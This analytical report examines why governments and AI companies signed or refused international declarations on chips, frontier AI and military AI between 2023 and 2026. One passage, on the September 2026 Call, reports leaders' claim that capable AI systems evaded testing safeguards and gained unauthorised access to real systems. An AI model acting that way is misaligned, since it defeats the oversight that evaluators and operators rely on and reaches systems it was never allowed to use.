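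The equipment controls fit the commercial explanation less well. A government using security as an excuse for protectionism would normally restrict foreign companies to help its own, but the Dutch restricted their own company, ASML. American toolmakers had a commercial reason to want the Dutch and Japanese to adopt similar controls, since they were losing Chinese customers to competitors. But they would have gained more if nobody had imposed controls.

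Commercial interests can also loosen controls. In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was a restricted version of an older design. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the decision a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but also a strategy of selling older chips to pay for newer ones. The United States was thus relaxing its own controls while recruiting partners to protect the supply chain. Since the partners had promised no controls, none of them could accuse it of breaking the agreement.

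The Elcano Royal Institute also reports that smugglers had been getting advanced chips to China through the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, and that Chinese-owned data centres in Singapore and Malaysia gave China another way to access them. The Emirates and Singapore have signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration. The two governments may intend to close these routes, or may hope that signing will spare them American pressure to do so. New licensing rules or prosecutions would be much better evidence that they intend to close the routes than their signatures are.

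## Why did governments sign or refuse declarations on frontier AI?

The chip coalitions exist to keep goods from reaching China, but several sponsors of declarations on frontier AI wanted both China and the United States to sign. Both did so at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Only one of the four later declarations in the table has both signatures.

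The last column counts the promises that an outsider could check. A promise counts if someone could find out within a few years whether the signatories had kept it, even if it has no deadline.

| Declaration | US | China | UK | France | India | Checkable promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | 1 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | 2 |
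| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | 0 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 (at launch) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No | No | Signed | Signed | No | 5 |

Computer Weekly reported that the Bletchley signatories recognised "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and loss of control. The only thing anyone could check was their plan to meet again in 2024. At the Paris summit, governments agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI and create a network of observatories on AI and jobs, neither of which has much to do with testing models. In New Delhi, they took note of several voluntary initiatives but promised nothing specific.

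The Paris Call of November 2026 has the most technical content. Governments and companies agree to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The companies alone promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks and to build ways of shutting the models down. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

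The number of checkable promises in a declaration doesn't explain who signed it. The New Delhi text and the September Call both have none, and all five governments signed the New Delhi text while none was among the September Call's first signatories. But the leaders who signed the September Call made demands of others, including mandatory testing before a model's release, and a government with its own AI companies could well dislike those demands.

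### Two opposite reasons for one refusal

President Macron hosted the February 2025 summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The French organisers called it an AI "action" summit instead of a safety summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, put attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, and judged that the larger number made agreement much harder. The final statement called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* counted 58 countries supporting it at first, and CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs.

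Britain and the United States both refused to sign. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted a British government spokesperson who agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The United States gave no official reason. Reuters reported no immediate explanation, and The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, later wrote that Washington had declined to give one. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This is probably right, because the statement contained plenty of each, but officials did not defend that position in public.

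The closest thing to an official account of the US refusal is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance warned against excessive regulation, ideological bias and the use of American AI for censorship. He also attacked two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, which covers personal data. Signing the statement would not have required governments to adopt either law, so this part of the speech reads more like a complaint about Europe than an objection to the text.

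Britain thought the statement did too little on global governance, while the United States apparently thought it did too much. The refusals alone did not show this difference, and many people put the two countries in the same camp.

### Was Britain following Washington?

It was reasonable to suspect that Britain had refused to sign to please Washington. Donald Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain, and the BBC described a government trying to stay on good terms with Washington while moving closer to the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Within days, the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would have pleased a US administration tired of the focus on safety.

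Britain's explanations were vague too. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would only sign initiatives in its national interest, Reuters reported. The government said the text did not reflect its positions on "opportunity and security", according to BusinessCloud. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

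Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, Starmer's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", and a government source rejected the idea that Britain was currying favour. These denials are weak evidence, since a government that was following Washington would have said the same.

Britain's actions at the summit are better evidence. It signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity, and the sustainability agreement would have been an odd choice if Britain had wanted to please an administration that objected to environmental language.

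Others with no interest in pleasing Trump also thought the statement was weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign it because it was so vague, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". So informed people shared Britain's stated objection. But vagueness may not be a good reason to refuse, because a government gives up very little by signing a vague text. A year later Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi Declaration, which offers no more practical clarity.

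Britain and the United States split in November 2026, when Britain signed the Paris Call and the United States did not. Macron was again the sponsor, but the content had changed. Signatories now promised to work together on evaluating frontier models, especially for loss of control and for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are the "harder questions around national security" that Britain had found lacking in 2025. This comparison varies the content and not the sponsor, the reverse of the earlier test, and it suggests that the content mattered to Britain.

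The comparison is flawed because Britain had changed prime minister. Suppose an onlooker thought in 2025 that Britain was equally likely to have followed Washington or to have judged the text on its merits. If Starmer had still been in office in November 2026, a government that followed Washington might have had a 20% chance of signing without Washington, and a government that judged texts on their merits a 60% chance. Britain's signature would then have lowered the onlooker's estimate that it had been following Washington from 50% to 25%. But Andy Burnham was prime minister by then and might have signed whatever Starmer's motive had been. If the 20% chance is therefore raised to 40%, the estimate falls only from 50% to 40%.

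Burnham also had a motive for signing that was unrelated to the text or the United States. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Burnham wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. That would have been hard to do without joining the main text in circulation. After the November meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that London hoped to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

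The most plausible explanation for Britain's refusal to sign the 2025 statement is that officials found it weak and ministers therefore saw no reason to annoy Washington by signing it. Both motives favored refusing, and the public record doesn't show which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

### What the United States will and won't sign

The US administration that refused to sign in Paris endorsed the New Delhi Declaration twelve months later, though it still opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected it. The declaration was easy to endorse despite this because it was about spreading the benefits of AI and everything in it was voluntary. The host may also have mattered. India joined the US-led Pax Silica in the same month, so refusing to sign India's declaration would have been awkward.

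Macron has had less success with Trump. Trump's first government did not join the 2018 Paris Call on cybersecurity or the Christchurch Call, and his second has not joined the 2025 summit statement or the Paris Call on AI. Four absences look more like dislike of the sponsor than two did, though the second government also had American AI companies to protect from the last two texts.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The offer did not include chip export controls, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted. The September Call appeared that day and asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, but the United States did not sign it.

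Washington evidently didn't object to sharing incident reports, even with its main rival. It may have objected to the rest of the Call, which included mandatory testing and a possible international institution, or to doing this work in a large group it didn't lead. A government that wants to share information about dangerous failures may also reasonably start with the only other country that builds comparable models.

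*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent then took part in Macron's meeting of 9 November but did not sign the result. An official who attends can argue about the wording and hear what others plan, and may report home that the text is still unacceptable. Sending a cabinet member also suggests that the United States took the subject seriously. Ten days later, at talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Vance had said something similar 21 months earlier, and this consistency is some evidence that the refusal came from conviction.

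The United States has faced similar objections as a sponsor. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to vague definitions in the text that became the San Francisco Declaration and clashed over the term "superintelligence". Britain had also complained of vague definitions in the French text in 2025, but signed the American one.

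### The September Call and the governments missing from it

The Finnish president's office published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models cross capability thresholds.

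*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries the next day. The absent governments included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

France's absence surprised people most, since Germany, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands had all signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported on 23 September that France had not signed "pour l'heure" (for the time being) and that its minister for AI had not commented. The article cautioned that a missing signature did not necessarily mean opposition to the principle. The Call was open to late endorsement, but it is unclear whether France ever signed. Seven weeks later, France launched its own declaration, whose signatories credit the September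 Call with helping to lay the groundwork.

France was very probably already planning its own meeting in September, and a government about to launch a declaration has little reason to promote another one. Several other absentees were in a similar position. Britain wanted an agreement at the G20, India had hosted a summit in February, Japan had launched a G7 process on AI in Hiroshima in 2023, and China was promoting an organisation of its own. In a study for Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) argued that the international framework for AI reflects geopolitical tensions and arises from the ambitions of many players with often divergent interests. The September list suggests that rivalry between hosts can divide friendly governments too.

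Whether a country has companies building frontier models explains the missing signatures about as well as political allegiance does. Most of the governments that signed have no such companies, so mandatory testing would mainly burden foreign firms. Nearly all of those firms are in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London, and France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. India and Japan fit this explanation less well. Canada and Germany, which have smaller AI developers, signed.

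The text that France wrote for November also suggests why France did not sign in September. The mandatory testing that leaders had wanted became evaluation that companies would support "where appropriate", and the possible international institution became a commitment to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". France, Britain and Japan refused the stronger text and signed the weaker one, as they would have done if they thought the September demands went too far. Governments that simply wanted to be seen with Macron would have done the same. No official from the three countries has explained the difference, so outsiders cannot choose between these accounts with much confidence.

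### Who signed in November

Nine governments signed the Paris Call at its launch. Early reports listed six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six and notes that the statement was still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gives 9 November as the date all nine signed. Stanciuc's article that evening still gave six, from the first list, which was already out of date. More governments may have joined since.

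The published texts also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include it among the areas where signatories agree results are urgent, but the Canadian copy doesn't. The word appears only in the introduction, so no promise depends on it, and Canada may have posted an earlier draft. But verification is one of the most contested subjects in AI governance, so a diplomat might care a good deal about whether the text mentioned it.

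All of the first six governments except France had also signed the September Call. But 15 of the 20 countries on the Finnish list, including Germany, Spain and Australia, were not among the nine in November. These 15 can't have found the French text too strict, since they had already demanded mandatory testing. Some may have found it too weak, as the French safety group CeSIA did when it said the declaration lacked teeth. Another possible explanation is that most governments weren't at Macron's meeting, which had only about 50 participants, including company executives and researchers.

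The Canadian list also includes ten companies that signed and four civil society supporters, including Ifri, represented by de Roucy-Rochegonde.

### China's signatures and its own organisation

China signed at Bletchley in 2023, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. It did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which dealt with severe risks, such as AI that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the statement's backers as the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and India. China also did not sign either declaration of autumn 2026.

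China has signed only texts with many signatories, and the ones it is absent from all came from smaller groups. This fits its public complaint about exclusive clubs, but the pattern may have nothing to do with China's preferences. Hosts who want a large attendance invite China, and smaller groups of like-minded governments may not have asked it to join.

The content of the 2025 statement suited Chinese interests. Its first adjective was "open", and the signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can run them. At the summit Fu Ying, a former Chinese official, argued that open-source models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek could be easier to regulate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who later backed the Paris Call, replied that they could also be easier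 to exploit. Signing also helped China diplomatically, because it looked cooperative on the day its main rival refused.

The texts of 2026 suited China less well. Independent evaluators would need access to Chinese laboratories, and the Paris Call's developers acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models. Neither government has much reason to accept such terms while the other stays out, because only its own companies would take on the testing. This is an ordinary reason for refusing and doesn't depend on blocs. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, which is almost word for word the principle in the September Call.

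China also sponsors an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, complained of restrictions on chips, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially poorer ones. The offer meets a need, since most countries can't afford to build or test large models. It would also give Chinese companies customers and give Beijing a say in technical standards.

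The September Call could look like competition to Beijing, because its signatories want to explore an institution that, like China's own organisation, would set standards. By signing, China would have endorsed a possible rival. The Chinese foreign ministry's criticism of closed groups applies less to the Call than to the San Francisco Declaration, because any leader could endorse the Call.

### Governments courted by both sides

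Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call although neither the United States nor China did. Several of them work closely with one or both. The Emirates, Singapore and Kazakhstan are in Pax Silica. South Africa and the Emirates belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye and the Emirates had signed the Seoul statement, which the United States signed and China did not.

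The Call addresses the needs of these governments. It warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI, and asks that every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. A health ministry in Nairobi that wants to know whether a model is safe to use has no laboratory to ask. Li's organisation offers similar help, so a government that needs it can reasonably take an interest in both the Call and the organisation.

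Signing was also safe because no great power had sponsored the Call and nobody had threatened its supporters, as American officials had done over shipping. A government that supports the Finnish text, joins the American coalition and sends a minister to Shanghai is not showing allegiance to any of the three.

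## Why did two declarations on military AI draw different signatories?

Governments have mostly negotiated over military AI separately from frontier AI. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It ended with a short Call to Action. On the same day the United States used the summit to launch its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The two texts cover largely the same topics and neither is legally binding, but China signed only the Call.

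This looks like a government accepting content from one sponsor and refusing it from another. Whether that is what happened depends on how similar the two declarations were in content.

### What signatories took on

The Call's wording below comes from REAIM (2023). The Declaration's wording comes from the final version of November 2023, available in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

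| Subject | REAIM Call to Action | US Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | States, companies, universities and others | States |
| International law | Signatories stress that military AI must comply with it | States should take steps to ensure this, such as legal reviews |
| Human responsibility | Signatories will work to keep humans accountable for decisions | Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses |
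| Testing | Signatories see a need to exchange lessons on reducing risk | States should test systems rigorously throughout their lives |
| Training | Signatories recognise a need for it | States should train users, partly so that they don't trust the machine too much |
| Malfunctions | Signatories stress the importance of safeguards | States should be able to respond, for example by switching a system off |
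| Reporting | Nothing | States will release "appropriate information" on what they have done |

The Call has almost no technical content. RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, complained that merely inviting states to cooperate might not be strong enough, and wanted proposals that could be tracked. The Declaration has somewhat more technical content. Outsiders can check whether a government has published anything about its progress, but each government decides what information is appropriate to publish, and few outsiders will ever see how an army tests its targeting software.

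China accepted the less demanding text and stayed out of the more demanding one, as a government judging only the content might have done. The February 2023 texts differed in both sponsor and content, so comparing them can't show how much each mattered. The later REAIM summits help because the Dutch and the South Koreans stayed closely involved while the content changed.

### Three summits and a declaration

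| Text | States attending | States signing | US | China | Nuclear weapons clause | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | About 60 | Signed | Signed | No | No commitment |
| US Political Declaration, final text, 2023 | – | 54 by March 2024 | Signed | No | No | States should test |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Over 90 | 61 | Signed | No | Yes | Further discussion |
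| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No | No | Signatories promote testing and write it into procurement |

Sources disagree about how many states signed the first declaration. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, gives more than 60. The figures for Seoul come from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, the organisers had not invited Russia to Seoul after its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence was not a refusal.

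The US Declaration grew quickly and then levelled off. It had 46 members in November 2023, counting the United States, and 54 by the following March, when Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) recorded plans for three working groups. An American official told Breaking Defense that the members were not a "usual suspects" list of NATO countries. That was partly true, since CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) names Libya and the Dominican Republic among them, but also close allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia.

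### Why China signed only the first text

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that China refused to endorse the 2024 Blueprint mainly because of a clause on nuclear weapons. The clause calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons (REAIM, 2024), which covers much more than the order to launch. A government that wanted AI to analyse early-warning data, for instance, might worry about the word "informing".

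The United States wrote this clause and included it in the first version of the Political Declaration in February 2023, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. It removed the clause before other states joined, according to CNAS, and the Blueprint then revived it almost word for word. Britain, France and the United States signed the Blueprint. China, India and Israel did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). All six have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it, so having them doesn't explain the split. Being an American ally explains it only partly, since Israel did not sign.

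China did not publicly confirm the nuclear explanation. In Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's own principles, such as prudence and a people-centred approach, and did not criticise the drafting.

The nuclear clause can't fully explain China's choices, because China also did not sign the final US Declaration or the 2026 Pathways, and neither contained the clause. Both texts list more measures for armed forces than the Call does. In the Pathways, REAIM invites states to conduct legal reviews of AI weapons, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents and make testing a condition of procurement. Many of these measures are qualified by phrases such as "where appropriate", but they are more specific than anything in the Call. Of the four texts, China signed the one with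 the least technical content.

Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily journalist, gave other reasons for China's 2026 refusal, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarised in English. Jin thought the principles were too vague and would lock in Western countries' lead, while China needed room to develop its own systems and catch up. Vagueness is a weak explanation, since China had signed a vaguer text three years earlier. The need for room is more plausible. When the US Declaration gained its first large group of members in 2023, analysts similarly told Wang, of the South China Morning Post, that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

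China has also preferred the United Nations all along, and recommended that route in The Hague and again in A Coruña. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted on a resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists five states against it and five abstaining, and China is in neither group. China evidently did not mind these two sponsors, but it had little to accept, since the resolution's main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks.

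Washington's sponsorship of the Declaration probably mattered, though the evidence is indirect. Members agreed to keep meeting and to "establish additional measures" they found appropriate, and the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary that one of the drafters co-wrote, describes the Declaration as the "beginning of a process". China would have been joining a group in which its main rival had written the first draft and would help to write the next. It would have had reason to worry about its influence over future content as much as about appearing to side with the United States.

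### Why the United States stopped signing

The fear that a voluntary text will lead to binding law is easier to document for the United States. In October 2025 it voted against the Dutch and South Korean resolution, having supported the previous year's. Just Security quotes its explanation that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global governance regime with control over American soldiers. The three days of informal talks that the resolution called for could not have created such a regime, so the United States was objecting to where they might lead.

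The worry has some basis, since even a non-binding text can affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. If a government promises legal reviews of its AI weapons, others may later argue that the laws of war already required them. But the same legal risk existed in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration signed both REAIM texts.

The American reversal came with a change of president and a broader change in military policy. Dislike of foreign sponsors doesn't explain it, because work on the American Declaration also stopped, in 2025. Many of the measures in the Pathways, including rigorous testing, legal reviews, training and well-defined uses, had been in the Declaration, so in 2026 the United States was refusing content it had largely written. A January 2026 strategy for the Department of War called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and limited the use of AI only to what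 is lawful. As with the Geneva Consensus Declaration, the new officials seem to have believed something different from the old ones, and they may also have enjoyed advertising their view.

### The governments in between

The Pathways lost other signatories as well. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), quoted delegates who said uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries hesitant. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington, or to a lesser extent Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) mentions both fear of a US annexation of Greenland and the momentum lost when the summit slipped from 2025 to 2026.

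The list of 45 signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing: the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All but the United States and Montenegro had co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution two months earlier, even though the United States voted against it. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection from Russia and may have become more careful as relations worsened. Yet Finland and Norway also border Russia and signed, as did Denmark, which had the most to lose over Greenland.

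The difference in content is a rival explanation here too. Some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn, and the Pathways are much more concrete than a resolution about holding talks. A government that expects to fight Russia with AI-guided drones might want to promise as little as possible. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would accept limits if its adversaries did but fears being the only one to keep them. The dilemma is weaker for a text that nobody can enforce, because a signatory could drop its promises if war came, so it matters most to governments that intend to keep them.

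### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States take more care over their positions when the outcome of talks might bind them. For over a decade, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons. An expert group has worked on the subject since 2017, and its members increasingly favour a two-tier approach that would ban the autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. They disagree about which weapons belong in each tier and whether the rules should be binding.

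That last question changes how governments read every clause. A state that ratified a binding protocol would have to change what its army buys, so the experts spent much of 2025 debating single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most others wanted to delete it because it might exempt machines that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as selecting and attacking them, because otherwise it might include guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to states' interests in a broad or narrow instrument. There was no comparable public dispute over REAIM's "appropriate safeguards".

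The votes don't follow alliances either. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, 164 states voted for it. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. If the United States had been voting to show allegiance, it would hardly have sided with Russia and North Korea against most of NATO. The United States and Russia have little in common on this issue except large armed forces and a wish to avoid restricting their future choices.

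The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what the expert group should do next. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the issue had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

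The talks ended on 21 November with states agreeing to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument but leaving open whether it will be legally binding. Campaigners regard this as a failure, although the group had previously been asked only to formulate elements of an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the Guardian, blames Russia for the weaker mandate, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

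A state's position in these talks reveals more than its REAIM signature, but mainly when the state has something to give up. Russia accepted the blame for blocking what most other states wanted, which is good evidence that it values these weapons. Panama has no army, so it gives up very little by supporting a ban. The consensus rule also hides some positions, since a government that privately does not want a treaty can stay quiet while Russia objects.

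The rule may also partly explain China's preference for the United Nations. China can veto any text within the convention, but it could only have refused to sign the American declaration. States that want a treaty could avoid the veto by moving to the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or by negotiating outside the UN, but the United States and Russia could then decline to join. Other states negotiated outside the UN to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

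## What did AI companies signal by signing or refusing?

Companies have stronger reasons than most states to sign a commitment to please its sponsor. A company that refuses a government's text on frontier AI may offend its largest customer or the office that licenses its exports, while a state that refuses a declaration on military AI risks some diplomatic awkwardness with its allies. Companies also have nonpolitical reasons to sign, some of which are easier to document.

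### What a company can gain from a government

Contracts are the simplest reward. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Export licences can be worth more, since Nvidia needs Washington's permission to sell its better chips in China. Companies also want permits and public support for data centres. On the day tech firms signed the White House Accord, Trump said their executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

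Governments can also punish companies that refuse their demands. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on how the armed forces could use them. Any company watching that dispute had a reason to sign the next time the president asked for signatures.

Investors are another audience for these commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and had warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. A promise of outside audits might reassure potential buyers of those shares. It also carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Breaking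 a promise is therefore a little riskier for a company than for a government, though the commission's leaders owe their jobs to the president.

Most of these companies sell in America, Europe and Asia, so they may sign whatever each government offers, just as states that want good relations with both camps may. Refusals and absences are more informative than signatures, provided the company had a chance to sign.

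### Who signed which text

| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, as of August 2025 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | No |
| Meta | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | No |
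| Nvidia | Signed later | No | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | No | Signed |

All ten signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea sponsored at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the launch and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

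The commitment had a fair amount of technical content and a deadline that anyone could check, but each company chose its own thresholds. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. Mistral was not among them, although it signed both later European texts.

The Chinese company Zhipu also signed in Seoul, although its government did not join the ministerial statement at the same summit. Beijing evidently did not see a company's signature as taking a side. Companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf, China and South Korea all signed, so a signature was very weak evidence of political allegiance.

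### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains duties that are legally binding under the AI Act. The Act requires developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU to document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

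The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the code tells companies what would satisfy them. It has three chapters.

| Chapter | Who it concerns | What signatories accept |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All developers of general-purpose models | Fill in a standard form describing each model and keep it up to date |
| Copyright | All developers of general-purpose models | Respect websites' instructions not to copy them, avoid known piracy sites, handle complaints |
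| Safety and security | Developers of the most capable models | Write a risk framework, report on each model before release, usually admit outside evaluators, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

The safety chapter has far more technical content than the Seoul commitments. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, had already judged that the first drafts contained promising advances in managing frontier AI risks.

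Signing changes how a company proves that it obeys the Act. A signatory can point to the code as evidence of compliance, though not conclusive proof, and the European Commission, which enforces these duties, mainly checks whether the company is following it. A company can legally refuse to sign, but it must then find another adequate method and explain why that method meets the Act's requirements, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

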